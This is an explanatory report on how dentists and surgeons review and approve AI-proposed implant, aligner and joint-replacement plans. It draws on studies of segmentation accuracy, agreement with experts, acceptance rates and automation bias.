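# Clinician review of AI-proposed treatment plans in dentistry and surgery

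## What does a clinician approve when an AI proposes a treatment plan?

A treatment plan specifies the course of treatment for one patient. A dental implant, for example, is a screw, usually titanium, that replaces the root of a lost tooth and carries an artificial crown. The plan sets the implant's length, diameter, position and angle before anyone drills. Clinicians have long made such plans by hand on a screen, often with a technician's help. Software can now draft plans for implants, the stages of clear aligners, joint replacements and radiotherapy, and the clinician then approves the plan instead of drawing it up. Approval is the clinician's recorded decision that the plan can go ahead or go to manufacture.

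Few dentists seem to work this way yet. In a mid-2026 survey of US dentists by the American Dental Association's Health Policy Institute, 43.3% of respondents used AI for at least one task in the practice (*Dentists Use AI to Make Appointments More Efficient, but Draw the Line*, 2026). About 22.8% used it for imaging and diagnostics and under 5% for treatment recommendations, and 82.6% had no plans to use it for treatment recommendations. One respondent worried that some dentists would rely on AI more than on their own diagnostic skills, and another had tried a tool for reading X-rays and put its accuracy at about 30%. The under-5% figure is only a rough guide to how many dentists approve AI-drafted plans, since a dentist who accepts a proposed implant position may not think of it as a "treatment recommendation". The institute also notes that other research finds higher use of AI in dentistry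 overall.

### One missing molar, from scan to surgery

Consider a patient who has lost a lower first molar and still has the teeth on either side of the gap.

The dentist takes two scans. A cone-beam CT (CBCT) is a three-dimensional X-ray that shows the bone and the canal of the nerve running through the lower jaw. A surface scan, made with a small camera in the mouth, records the teeth and gums. At this stage the software only produces images. The clinician reads the CBCT to confirm that there is enough bone, as in the workflow that *Comparison of the accuracy of guided implant surgery between two implant-planning software* describes. The clinician also decides that the patient should have an implant rather than a bridge, a removable denture or no replacement, which is probably the largest decision in the case. It depends partly on what the patient wants, can afford and is healthy enough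 to have, which neither scan shows. The planning software starts from that decision.

Next the software marks which parts of the CBCT are bone, tooth or nerve canal, a step called segmentation, and lines up the two scans in one model. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a tool of this kind, Dentsply Sirona's DS Core CBCT Anatomy. The company's test results, which the FDA (2026) published with the clearance, use the Dice score. It compares the volume A that the software marked with the volume B that dentists marked:

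Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A score of 100% means perfect overlap. The mean was 93% for teeth, 94% for the jaw and 78% for the nerve canal (75% in women, 80% in men). The canal is a thin tube, and shifting its outline by a fraction of a millimetre lowers the overlap sharply, so 78% is less worrying than it would be for a thicker structure. However, the canal is also the structure a dentist most needs to avoid when placing a lower-molar implant, because damage to the nerve can leave the lip and chin numb. Experts passed 90% of the alignments between the two kinds of scan, but only 66% for two makes of CBCT scanner that contributed few scans to the test.

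Dentsply Sirona writes that the tool "does not direct treatment" and leaves oversight to the clinician. The tests covered only the software's output and did not measure whether a dentist would notice a misplaced canal. To correct one, the dentist has to scroll through the slices, compare the coloured outline with the grey image under it, and redraw the outline where the two don't match. Some tools, such as Segmentron Viewer, let the user edit the marked structures directly. The FDA (2025) cleared Segmentron Viewer in September 2025, but the clearance limits the exported 3D files to educational purposes.

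In *Clinical Feasibility of AI‐Driven Automated Virtual Dental Implant Placement*, Elgarba, Fontenele and colleagues (2025) tested a commercial platform, Relu Creator, on cases of single missing lower molars and premolars. The operator picked the tooth site, and the software proposed the implant's size, position and angle in under a minute. Its developers had trained it to keep the implant at least 2 mm from the nerve canal, 1.5 mm from neighbouring teeth and 3 mm from any neighbouring implant, and to align it as a compromise between the axis of the future crown and that of the adjacent teeth. The clinician then reviews the proposal and approves or modifies it.

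Nobody in that study received an implant from an AI plan. Specialists in Leuven had already treated all 32 patients, drilling freehand, and the researchers ran the planner on the old scans afterwards. They also left out patients who needed extra bone or gum tissue and scans with severe artefacts, so the results describe the easier cases. In a similar exercise, Das, Siva and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Between Artificial Intelligence-Based and Expert Consensus Implant Planning*, took length, diameter, position and angle from another planner for 50 back-tooth sites, without adjusting anything. They warn that agreement with expert planners is not evidence of clinical accuracy. (Their paper needs some care in any case: it gives a mean age of 26 for patients aged 42 to 60.)

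The distance limits are a safeguard, but they depend on the segmentation. The 2 mm is the distance to the canal as the software has drawn it. If that outline is 1 mm too low, an implant that appears 2 mm from the canal on the screen is only 1 mm from it in the jaw. The clinician also has to judge what the limits do not cover, such as whether the crown will meet the opposing teeth properly and whether the practice uses the proposed implant. The planner in Leuven proposed only Biotech implants, while the specialists had placed several other brands.

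Once the dentist is satisfied with the plan, the software can design a surgical guide, a template that fits over the teeth and holds the drill to the planned angle and depth. On Innolitics, a site that reposts FDA device summaries, the entry for the planning program exoplan says guide design uses surface data and "approved implant positions". The dentist can move the implant on screen before approval, but the finished guide has a hole in a fixed place. *Clinical Applicability of Artificial Intelligence–Driven Implant Planning and Surgical Guide Design*, a study of upper front teeth, lists badly aligned scans, outdated implant libraries, printing tolerances and warped resin among the things that can still make a guide inaccurate. So the dentist also has to check that the guide seats fully in the mouth.

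During the operation, the clinician drills through the guide, freehand, or with a robot. According to a summary on Innolitics, the Yomi robotic system accepts automatic segmentation from Relu Creator, so an outline from the start of the case can inform the drilling. The surgeon can still change the depth, choose another implant, or stop.

The clinician's approval is recorded after planning and before the surgical guide is made, but it covers everything up to that point: the choice of an implant over other treatments, the alignment of the scans, the outline of the nerve, the shape of the future crown, and the implant on the screen. A full review checks the plan against the patient's images, records and wishes. Reading only the plan's summary is a much weaker check, because any nerve clearance it lists comes from the plan's own segmentation, which may be wrong.

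### Marking tools, planners and agents

How much there is to approve depends on the kind of system. Some tools only mark findings. For example, DTX Studio Clinic supports treatment planning and guided implant surgery, but it also has a separate detection function. According to a summary on Innolitics (2023), this function analyses X-rays taken inside the mouth and marks decay, tartar, bone loss and a few other findings while the dentist looks at the same image. It produces no plan, and the dentist can check each mark against the image. Conventional planning programs also leave the plan to the dentist. In one that Innolitics lists, the dentist positions the implant and the program warns if it would collide with the nerve or another implant. Such a warning is an automatic check if it comes from a fixed rule, separate from the planner, that flags or blocks a plan outside set limits.

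A planner like the one in Leuven runs the same steps each time a person starts it and returns a finished plan. The dentist then has to review several linked values at once, none of which he or she chose, and work out what, if anything, is wrong with them.

An agent chooses its own steps and tools. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, limit their review to agents in which a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, drives the planning and decisions and can use tools, keep a memory or take actions. Given the molar case, a planning agent might choose whether to rerun a poor segmentation, which implant sizes to compare, and when to stop and ask the dentist to decide, which is called the handover. A dentist who approves the agent's plan also approves the steps it took to produce it, and the final picture doesn't show any step it skipped. Such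 agents are still uncommon in the research literature. Of the 49 studies of medical agents that Vatsal and colleagues reviewed, about 59% included no treatment planning or prescribing.

Research agents in dentistry mainly interpret dental data and reason over it. *OralAgent* (Hao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) connects a language model to 22 image-analysis tools and a library of 368 textbooks. The model reviews the results so far, identifies what is missing and calls more tools until it can answer or needs more information from the user. In one example, OralAgent located tooth 46, the lower right first molar, and then ran three more models to assess disease in the tooth, bone loss around it and the state of the nerve canal. On a benchmark of dental images, it averaged 3.67 tool calls per case and scored higher overall than every system it was compared with. It reads only 2D images, and Hao and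 colleagues leave 3D imaging to future work, so OralAgent could not plan an implant's position from a CBCT scan.

*DentAgent* (Meng, Dai and colleagues, 2026) divides the work among five specialist agents with 33 tools between them. A coordinating model identifies missing evidence, sends agents to collect it and keeps their findings in a shared record that notes gaps and conflicts. DentAgent can work with 3D surface scans, but not yet with CBCT. On images that could show several conditions together, it reached a hit rate of 76.6%, compared with 59.3% for senior specialists, but when the task was to pick a single category, it was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 81.4% for the specialists. Meng and colleagues present it as an adjunct for clinicians and have not yet evaluated it prospectively. Neither OralAgent nor DentAgent returns an implant position, and neither is an approved planner.

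### How an approval goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, even when contrary evidence is available. *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts that researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues in a discussion of hiring software. That definition emphasises that people use the machine's cue in place of looking for themselves. In the molar case, the CBCT open on the screen shows the nerve canal running above the coloured outline, but the dentist relies on the program's report of an acceptable distance.

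If the dentist then approves the implant and drills into the canal, that is a commission error, which means doing something wrong because the system proposed it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines the term more narrowly, as following incorrect advice despite having contradictory clinical information. A dentist who never opened the slices had no contradictory information but caused the same numbness in the patient's lip, so the broader definition is more useful for plan review.

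An omission error occurs when a clinician fails to act because the system did not point out a problem. Suppose the CBCT shows an infection at the root tip of the premolar next to the gap. If the planner only measures the distance to that tooth, it returns a plan that is correct in what it covers but has no warnings, and the dentist places an implant beside an untreated infection.

Dentists can also trust the software too little and reject or change a correct proposal, which is called under-reliance. For example, a dentist might swap a well-placed 10 mm implant for a shorter one out of general suspicion, leaving the crown with less support. Even a harmless change takes time that the software was supposed to save.

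*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment that used prescribing scenarios, not dental plans, and found both commission and omission errors. Correct computer advice cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect advice raised them by 86.6%. When the system failed to give a needed alert, participants missed 28.7% more errors than in a control condition with no alerts. Omission errors were somewhat more common than commission errors, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of three conditions.

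### An approval without a check

None of these errors makes the approval formally invalid, although what the law expects of the clinician is a separate question. A program can release a plan once an authorized user clicks to approve it. It can record the user's name, the time and the version of the plan without recording whether the user looked at a single cross-section, and the guide design can start whether or not they did.

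The results usually won't show whether a clinician reviewed the plans before approving them. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 in every 100 proposed plans contain a serious error. A dentist who approves all 100 without opening them is right 98 times and has an acceptance rate (the share of plans approved without change) of 100%. A dentist who reviews every plan fully and rejects only the two bad ones has an acceptance rate of 98%.

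Reliable software probably makes this worse. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who accept a system's guidance and stop searching for confirming evidence, and adds that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks to do and when they are at the end of a shift. A dentist who opens the molar plan at six in the evening, with a patient in the chair and after a month of good plans from the software, meets all three conditions. Researchers therefore test whether reviewers are really checking by putting a known mistake into a plan or recommendation and counting how many reviewers catch it.

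## How do dentists receive, change and approve AI-proposed plans?

Dentists probably approve more software-drafted plans for clear aligners than for any other treatment. An aligner is a removable transparent tray that pushes certain teeth a fraction of a millimetre, and the patient switches to the next tray in the series every week or two. The treatment plan is a 3D model of the teeth moving from their present position to the intended one, with the number of trays and a list of jobs for the dentist. These jobs can include bonding attachments, which are small bumps of resin that give the tray something to grip, and interproximal reduction, which means filing a little enamel from between neighbouring teeth to make room. Mistakes in filing are permanent because enamel doesn't grow back.

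Align Technology, which makes Invisalign aligners, announced ClinCheck Live Plan in October 2025. This feature of its ClinCheck planning software returns the first version of a plan in about 15 minutes instead of days. The company planned a worldwide roll-out for early 2026, and its page for dentists, *Treatment planning control & efficiency*, now presents the feature as available.

### From scan to aligner plan

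The dentist scans the patient's teeth with Align's iTero scanner and fills in a one-page prescription form called Flex Rx. The form loads the dentist's stored preferences and has space for instructions about this patient. According to Align Technology's *ClinCheck Live Plan*, the default preferences come from data analysis, established protocols and feedback from customers and staff. Dentists can change them in a template editor, and each change then applies to all their future Flex Rx cases. This saves a lot of typing, but a badly chosen setting also ends up in every later plan, and the dentist may not notice it because the plan looks like their usual ones.

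The software applies the preferences to the scan, builds the 3D plan and runs a series of quality checks. Mitra Derakhshan, Align's chief clinical officer, gave examples in an interview with Orthodontic Products: the system tests whether the 3D model is sound and complete, looks for anomalies and confirms key anatomical markers. If the scan or the plan fails a check, the system hands the case to a CAD designer at the company (a technician who builds plans on a computer) rather than to the dentist, and the plan arrives on the ordinary timetable. Derakhshan didn't give the limits that trigger a failure or say how many plans fail. Her examples mostly concern whether the software has a good model to work from, so a plan could presumably pass all of these checks and still move a tooth further than the surrounding bone allows.

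Live Plan accepts first orders for five Invisalign packages, from the full Comprehensive treatment down to Touch Up. *ClinCheck Live Plan*, an article that Align sponsored on a British dental news site, lists what it doesn't accept:

- orders that include a CBCT scan
- children's cases
- treatments with features that bring the lower jaw forward
- Invisalign Smile Architect, which combines aligners with restorations such as veneers
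- orders on the older prescription form

The CBCT exclusion matters most for review because a surface scan doesn't show roots or bone. To check whether the planned movement keeps the roots inside the bone, a dentist has to compare the plan with X-rays that the fast route did not use in three dimensions.

Align's own figures for Live Plan cover January to June 2025, before the public announcement. The company counted 230,601 qualifying orders. Of these, 91.17% were ready for review within 15 minutes of Align receiving all the materials, and the median was 7 minutes. The qualifying orders made up 47.26% of all orders with a preferences template, so about 43% of template orders both qualified and arrived within 15 minutes. (Align also claims that more than half of all 487,972 template orders with an iTero scan were ready in that time, so some orders outside the qualifying group must have been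 fast too.)

These figures measure delivery, so a plan with a serious mistake counts as a success if it arrives in seven minutes. Align Technology also surveyed about 85 dentists who had used Live Plan. It asked whether the speed let them plan "in the moment" and whether patients got their aligners sooner. Neither question was about errors or how closely the dentists had reviewed the plans.

### Editing and approving the plan

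The dentist can now inspect the proposed movements, show them to the patient, change them or approve them. The dentist can use the Plan Editor to change the general approach, such as how the plan relieves crowding, how much enamel to remove, or how the plan corrects the front-to-back fit of the bite. With 3D Controls, the dentist can make finer adjustments and compare versions side by side. A dentist who wants something else can still write instructions for a CAD designer and wait for a new version. Once the dentist approves the plan, Align makes the aligners.

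Brian Amy, an Oklahoma orthodontist who adopted Live Plan early, told Orthodontic Products that he makes minor adjustments to the plan, approves the case the same day and can deliver aligners 7 to 10 days after the first consultation. He trusts the first plans to be close to what he wants because they follow his coded preferences.

A good argument for same-day approval is that the dentist has just examined the patient, remembers the mouth, and can look again if the patient is still in the chair. A dentist who opens the plan three days later has only the records and a fading memory. But Amy says that going from a scan to a plan within minutes adds excitement to the visit, and it is probably hard to tell an excited patient that the plan needs another hour's thought. No independent study seems to have measured whether same-day approval makes review better or worse.

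Some dentists pay someone else to do the planning. *Planning for predictability* (2026), a promotional article for MiSmile's planning service, claims that the service planned more than 20,000 Invisalign cases in 12 months, at £50 each after a free first case. The dentist still has to approve the plan, but may assume that the specialist who worked on it dealt with any problems. The specialist presumably hasn't examined the patient and can only work from the records the dentist sent.

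### How often do orthodontists change the first plan?

No independent figures seem to exist on how often dentists edit Live Plan proposals. The nearest evidence is *Treatment planning protocols with the Invisalign appliance* (2023), which compared Align's first plan with the one the orthodontist finally accepted for 431 patients who started treatment between 2018 and 2022. The patients came from a database to which 16 experienced orthodontists in Australia, New Zealand and the United States had contributed.

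Orthodontists accepted the first plan for about 13% of patients overall. They accepted it for 54 (16.4%) of the patients who needed no extractions and for 2 of the 101 (2%) who had teeth removed. The median patient needed three versions, and one needed 14. The accepted plans had attachments on more teeth and enamel filing in more places than the first plans. In patients without extractions, the median number of aligners rose from 24.5 to 26.

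The paper concludes that relying on Align's proposals might have led to inappropriate treatment. That goes a bit further than the data, because nobody treated a comparison group with the unedited plans. The researchers also didn't record why the orthodontists made their changes. An extra attachment might correct a mistake or be a matter of taste, or the first plan might have worked just as well. Some of the 87% of patients whose plans were changed may therefore be cases of under-reliance. The study does show that these orthodontists were looking at the plans.

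Live Plan should reduce edits, since the stored preferences already include much of what an orthodontist would otherwise ask for. Derakhshan says that pilot practices report fewer revisions. If the acceptance rate under Live Plan turned out to be 60%, it could mean that the first plans had become much better, that orthodontists who get a familiar-looking plan in seven minutes examine it less closely, or both. Figures for extraction cases would be especially useful, because orthodontists almost never accepted the first plan in those cases and Align's list of exclusions doesn't mention them.

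Orthodontists also sometimes depart from a plan after approving it. In *Clear aligner therapy practices among orthodontists practicing in Canada*, a small survey, 29 of 57 orthodontists who used aligners (50.9%) said they routinely remove less enamel than the initial plan specifies. If the trays are designed for space that the orthodontist didn't create, the teeth may not move as modeled.

Teeth often don't move as planned, even when everyone follows the plan. *Does the need for refinement sets of orthodontic clear aligners correlate* reports a survey of 188 orthodontists who had completed 2,937 aligner treatments in two years. About 70% of the treatments needed additional aligners after the first series, and 22% needed two or more additional series. In *Predictability of Deep Bite Correction and Curve of Spee Flattening*, a retrospective study of patients whose upper front teeth covered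 too much of the lower ones, Invisalign achieved an average of 55% of the reduction in the first ClinCheck plan. At that rate, a patient whose plan was to reduce a 5 mm overlap to 2 mm would still have an overlap of about 3.3 mm.

The deep-bite paper suggests planning more movement than the patient needs, to make up for the shortfall. An experienced orthodontist may therefore approve a plan whose final picture looks overcorrected and send back one that looks perfect, while a dentist who relies mainly on the picture could easily do the opposite.

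### How software plans an implant

Implant planning uses a CBCT scan as well as a surface scan, and it involves placing one object instead of moving many teeth in stages. *Clinical Applicability of Artificial Intelligence–Driven Implant Planning and Surgical Guide Design* describes the steps for Relu Automate, a commercial platform from Leuven.

Neural networks first segment the CBCT coarsely, then more finely. The software aligns the surface scan with the segmented CBCT by repeatedly matching points on one surface to the nearest points on the other and shifting the scan to bring them closer. It then joins the crowns from the surface scan to the roots from the CBCT and places the upper and lower jaws in their normal bite.

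Next, the software sets the prosthetic target by designing the missing crown on screen. Dentists call this design a wax-up because technicians used to carve it in wax. The crown is designed before the implant is positioned because the implant has to support it in a useful position. In the front of the mouth, tilting the implant a few degrees can move the screw hole from the back of the tooth to the front.

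The planner then looks for a position that suits both the crown and the bone. Besides the distances from nerves and teeth in the molar example, the front-tooth planner aimed for at least 2 mm of bone on the lip side and 1 mm on the palate side. The paper describes these as targets, not mandatory limits. The median thickness on the lip side was 2.0 mm, which the paper counts as meeting the target, but a quarter of the AI plans left 1.4 mm or less. The expert's plans had the same median, and a quarter of them left 1.7 mm or less. A dentist therefore has to check the measurement in each patient's plan and can't assume that the software has kept 2 mm of bone.

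The operator chooses the implant brand, and the software selects a diameter and length from that brand's digital library. In the front-tooth study, the software also chose the metal sleeve that holds the drill and designed the surgical guide without human input. This is quick, but the dentist may first see the plan after the software has designed the guide. If the dentist then moves the implant by a millimetre, someone has to redesign the guide.

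### How much faster, and how close to the experts?

*Automating virtual dental implant planning* (Elgarba, Dawood and colleagues, 2026) compared AI plans, an expert's plans and the implants that specialists had placed in 32 patients. Each patient was missing one tooth, at the back of the mouth in 20 cases and at the upper front in 12. The software took 150 seconds on average from uploading the scans to exporting the plan, and the expert took 429. In the front-tooth study, which covered 35 cases and also timed the guide design, the median time fell from 420 to 246 seconds (41.4%). Elgarba and colleagues' 2025 study of lower back teeth reported a much larger difference, 36 seconds against 373, but it timed only a fifth of its 32 cases, and the expert used a different program.

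The exact times deserve some caution because the 2025 and 2026 papers give identical standard deviations (7.3 seconds for the software and 113 for the expert) around different means, which may be a coincidence or an error. More importantly, the times cover only producing a plan, so they don't show how much time is saved once a clinician has reviewed it. The 2026 paper gives an expected review time of "a few seconds". That may be long enough to see that an implant is in the right gap, but hardly long enough to follow the nerve canal through the CBCT slices.

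In the front-tooth study, the AI and expert implant positions differed by an average of 0.96 mm at the top of the implant and 1.24 mm at the tip, and their angles differed by an average of 4.3°. The researchers set a limit of 2 mm for the difference at the tip, and 30 of the 35 cases (85.7%) were within it. The largest difference among the other five was 3.1 mm. These patients had good scans and plenty of bone, so harder cases might well show larger differences.

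Differences at the tip tend to be larger because the implant acts as a lever. If two implants enter the bone at the same point but at different angles, the distance between their tips is roughly:

tip difference = implant length × sin(angle between them)

An 8° error in angle shifts the tip of a 10 mm implant by about 1.4 mm. A plan can therefore look right at the gum but be noticeably off near the nerve, which is a reason to check the tip separately.

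The 2 mm limit comes largely from research on how far implants end up from their planned positions after guided surgery. But here it applies to the distance between two plans, before any drilling. Surgery adds its own deviation, which can cancel the difference between the plans or add to it.

Das and colleagues tested a different product, Planmeca Romexis, on 50 back-tooth sites. Two implantologists planned each case independently and then agreed on a single plan. The AI's plan fell in the same category as theirs in 86% of cases for length, 90% for diameter, 84% for position and 88% for angle. However, the categories were broad. Those for angle were under 10°, 10° to 20° and over 20°, so plans at 11° and 19° would count as agreeing. The exact angle matched in only 24% of cases, although 82% were within 5°. The 90% for diameter also seems to refer to size classes rather than exact diameters.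 The average difference in diameter was 0.3 mm, so if 45 of the 50 diameters had been identical, the other five would have had to differ by an average of 3 mm.

Das and colleagues also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa ranged from 0.75 to 0.82 between the AI and the consensus, and from 0.88 to 0.93 between the two implantologists before they had discussed the cases. The software agreed fairly closely with the experts, but less closely than they agreed with each other.

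### Why agreement with experts is not a patient outcome

None of these comparisons measured whether an implant placed from an AI plan healed, lasted, left the lip numb or supported a working crown, which are the outcomes patients care about. The front-tooth paper acknowledges that it uses closeness between plans as a stand-in for clinical success and that prospective trials still have to test whether the two are linked.

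A planner's average distance from the expert's plan may not reflect the quality of its plans. The expert's plan might not be the best one, so a planner that differs from it might be right. The difference might also be harmless, as when two positions 1.5 mm apart both leave plenty of bone, or small but serious, if the nerve lies on that side. A 1.5 mm difference counts equally in the average in all of these cases.

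The 2026 study of 32 mixed cases found no statistically significant differences between AI plans, expert plans and placed implants on measures such as distance from the nearest vital structure. But a study of 32 patients can miss a real difference, and two results were close to the usual threshold for significance (p = .05 for depth in the bone and .06 for alignment with the planned crown). Comparing averages can also hide differences in individual patients, because two sets of plans can have the same median distance from the nerve even if one set places implants much closer to it in some patients and much farther away in others.

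The Leuven studies are also partly circular. In both 32-patient studies, the expert planned the implants in the same platform that had segmented the scans, and the researchers measured distances to bone and nerve on the software's own models. If the canal outline was wrong and the expert did not notice this on the CBCT, the AI plan, the expert plan and the measurements would all contain the same error, and the study would report good agreement. Most of this evidence comes from one research group and one hospital, so some patients may appear in more than one study.

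Comparing plans with placed implants is a little closer to practice. In the 2025 study, the tips of the AI-planned implants were a median of 2.0 mm from the tips of the implants that surgeons had placed freehand. The expert's plans were nearly as far from the same implants, at 1.8 mm, so much of the gap probably comes from freehand drilling, but the researchers didn't have the surgeons' original plans to check. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Expertise in Implant Treatment Planning* also used radiographs taken after surgery as its reference, for 30 patients. According to Das and colleagues, it found smaller deviations and shorter planning times with AI assistance. However, where a surgeon placed an implant doesn't show that the position was the best one or that the implant lasted.

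### A consistent planner repeats its errors

The Leuven software produced exactly the same plan when the researchers ran it twice on the same case. When experts repeated their own plans, the median surface distance between the two attempts was about 0.4 to 0.7 mm, depending on the study. The papers present the software's repeatability as an advantage, and in some ways it is, because the plan doesn't depend on whether the operator is tired or which colleague is on duty.

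However, repeatability covers only part of what can go wrong. Statisticians divide a method's average squared error into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Variance is how much the results scatter, and bias is how far their average lies from the correct answer. Running a planner twice on one scan measures only the scatter. Suppose a planner always places implants 1.5 mm too close to the cheek. Its variance is zero, but its mean squared error is 2.25 mm². An expert whose plans scatter around the correct position with a standard deviation of 0.7 mm has a lower mean squared error, 0.49 mm², even though the plans vary.

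Running the software again therefore doesn't give the dentist a second opinion. If it drew the nerve canal too low the first time, it will do so again and propose the same implant. A colleague who plans the case from the images might put the implant somewhere else, and the disagreement would at least prompt the dentist to look again. The studies repeated the planning on the same scans rather than scanning anyone twice, so it is unclear how much the plan would change if the patient had moved slightly or the clinic had used another scanner.

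The same error can also recur in other patients. If the software handles a certain jaw shape or make of scanner badly, every patient with that jaw shape or scanned with that make may get a similarly faulty plan, much as one bad setting in an aligner template affects all later orders. But a recurring error is easier to find than a random one. Once a dentist or the manufacturer recognises the pattern, they know which plans to recheck, and the manufacturer can correct the software for everyone. However, Das and colleagues warn that an update may affect reproducibility, so a dentist who has learned the weak points of one version can't assume that the next version has the same ones.

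## How often do surgeons change AI-proposed operating plans?

Orthodontists changed 87% of Invisalign's first plans, but nobody recorded their reasons. Studies of joint replacement also omit surgeons' reasons for changing plans, but some record which implant the surgeon finally used, so readers can compare the approved plan with the operation.

### What a knee or hip plan specifies

In a total knee replacement, the surgeon cuts off the worn ends of the thigh bone (femur) and shin bone (tibia) and fits metal implants onto the bones. *Artificial Intelligence Based Patient-Specific Preoperative Planning Algorithm for Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Lambrechts, Wirix-Speetjens and colleagues, 2022) lists 14 settings for the plan, seven for each bone: the implant's size, three angles and three positions, including how much bone to remove. The settings affect each other, so a deeper cut can require a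 smaller implant. An implant that overhangs the bone can irritate the surrounding tissue, and placing the femoral implant at the wrong tilt can notch the bone and make a fracture more likely.

A hip replacement has a cup for the socket and a stem that goes inside the femur. *AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied plans that gave the cup's size and two angles, the centre of the new joint, the stem's size and alignment, and targets for leg length and for how far out the femur sits from the joint.

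For a guided knee replacement, a technician traditionally drafts a default plan from an MRI or CT scan. The surgeon can adjust any setting before approving the plan, and the manufacturer then makes disposable guides that fit the patient's bones and direct the cuts. *Artificial intelligence-assisted three-dimensional preoperative planning with patient-specific cutting guides* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which AI software drafts the plan. The surgeon and a team of engineers adjust the cuts and the implant before the hospital prints the guide. During the operation, the surgeon tests how tight the joint is before settling the implant's final position and the thickness of the plastic insert.

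Surgeons changed most of the older default plans. Lambrechts and colleagues cite one study in which 91.1% of 45 knee plans needed changes and another in which corrections took 8 minutes on average. Surgeons change so many knee plans partly because each plan has 14 settings. If a surgeon had an independent 5% chance of changing each setting, about 51% of plans would have at least one change. It therefore makes little sense to compare the acceptance rate for knee plans with the rate for single dental implants, which have fewer settings.

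The rate also depends heavily on who reviews the plans. In *High intra- and inter-observer reliability of planning implant size*, Schoenmakers, Theeuwen and colleagues (2020) gave four experienced surgeons the same 40 technician-made knee plans three times, in random order and without showing them their earlier versions. The surgeons changed the depth of the tibial cut in 40, 36, 19 and 1 of the 40 cases. Nobody changed three other settings, so the reliability score for those was a perfect 1.00. Schoenmakers and colleagues point out that surgeons can get a high score either by making the same corrections each time or by leaving the proposal alone.

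### A planner trained on past corrections

Lambrechts and colleagues, from the planning company Materialise and KU Leuven, tried to predict each surgeon's changes to the manufacturer's default plan. They collected the default plan and the surgeon's approved plan for 5,409 knee replacements that 39 surgeons performed in 2019 and 2020. For each surgeon, they trained separate models on about 70% of the cases and tested them on the rest. The models used measurements of the patient's bones and the default settings to predict the plan the surgeon would approve.

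The researchers counted each change of 0.5 mm, half a degree or one implant size as one correction, so moving a cut by 2 mm counted as four. On average, the default plans differed from the approved plans by 7.13 corrections, and the AI plans by 3.76.

The average number of corrections fell by 47%, but Lambrechts and colleagues put the improvement at 39.7%. *Reliability of artificial intelligence in predicting total knee arthroplasty component sizes* (Salman, Khatkar and colleagues, 2023) repeats the before and after averages and the 39.7% figure without explaining the mismatch. Lambrechts and colleagues probably calculated the percentage reduction for each surgeon and then averaged the percentages. Suppose one surgeon's corrections fall from 10 to 4 (60%) and another's from 2 to 1.6 (20%). The average of the two percentages is 40%, but the average number of corrections falls from 6 to 2.8,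 or 53%. In the study, too, the surgeons who had made the most corrections tended to improve the most.

No surgeon reviewed an AI plan in this study. The figure of 3.76 corrections counts the differences between the AI's plan and a plan the surgeon had made earlier, starting from the default. A surgeon who started from the AI's plan might have accepted a half-degree difference or changed something else. The AI plans matched the femoral implant size in the surgeon's own plan in 82.2% of cases, compared with 68.4% for the defaults. A match doesn't necessarily mean the plan was best, because surgeons still disagree about how to align a new knee and the evidence on long-term results hasn't settled the matter. A surgeon's bad habits can also carry over into the AI's plans, as a bad setting in an aligner template does.

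### Ninety-five hip plans and no changes

Lu and colleagues studied 95 hip replacements that one senior surgeon in Ningde, China, performed between 2019 and 2023, all planned with the same AI software. In 52 cases the hip had not formed properly, and in 43 an old infection had damaged the joint. The surgeon reviewed the software's outline of the bones and its plan, and could edit both, but accepted every plan as generated.

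The surgeon often departed from the plan in the operating room. The implanted cup was the planned size in 59.6% of the malformed hips and 65.1% of the infection cases, so about 36 of the 95 cups differed in size from the plan, about 15 of them by more than one size. The stem size differed in about 34 cases, usually by one size.

The results were mostly good. The median difference in leg length after surgery was 1 mm, about 93% of the cups were within a commonly used range of angles, and no patient needed another operation on the hip within two years. Two patients, both with an old hip infection, had lasting sciatic nerve injuries. Lu and colleagues link these injuries to scarring and tight tissue around such hips, but the study can't show whether a different plan would have prevented them.

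### Why might a surgeon change nothing?

The plans may simply have been good. The leg lengths and cup angles fit this explanation, although they also reflect the surgeon's skill and the changes made during surgery. The size matches fit it less well. *The accuracy of artificial intelligence in 3D preoperative planning*, a review of hip-replacement studies, cites exact cup-size matches of 66.7%, 74.6% and 94% with AI planning. Lu's figures are at the low end, perhaps because these hips were harder to plan.

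The surgeon may also have checked the plans only lightly, but Lu and colleagues give no review times, so it is hard to tell. In one case, the team seems to have reviewed the plan carefully and still left it unchanged. The smallest available stem was too big for the space inside a 70-year-old woman's femur, so the team prepared for extra work on the bone, cut the femur during the operation and implanted the planned sizes.

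Easy cases, which can also raise an acceptance rate, are a weak explanation here because 21 of the 95 patients had a severely dislocated hip and 24 needed the surgeon to cut through the femur. However, the study excluded scans that were inadequate for planning, which may have removed the cases in which the software would have done worst. Selection can also lower an acceptance rate. In Liu and colleagues' knee study, surgeons were more likely to recommend AI planning to patients with more severe deformities, so difficult knees could partly explain a low acceptance rate there.

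Finally, the surgeon may have postponed the corrections. A surgeon who can choose another cup during the operation has little reason to adjust its size on a screen the week before. I think this explains at least some of the 36 changed cups, but Lu and colleagues don't report the reasons for the changes. Some were probably responses to bone quality or tissue tension that the scan did not show, rather than corrections to the plan. Dentists can also postpone some corrections to an implant plan, but they can't alter aligner trays that the company has already made.

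### Which records would separate the explanations?

Researchers could test surgeons' checking most directly by planting errors, because they would know which plans were wrong. To find out whether the plans were good, they could have a second surgeon plan each case from the scans without seeing the AI's proposal, then ask a panel to compare the two plans without knowing which was which. Each case would need more than one extra plan, because a difference between two plans may be no larger than the usual difference between two surgeons. The four surgeons in Schoenmakers' study, for example, agreed poorly on the sideways position of the tibial implant.

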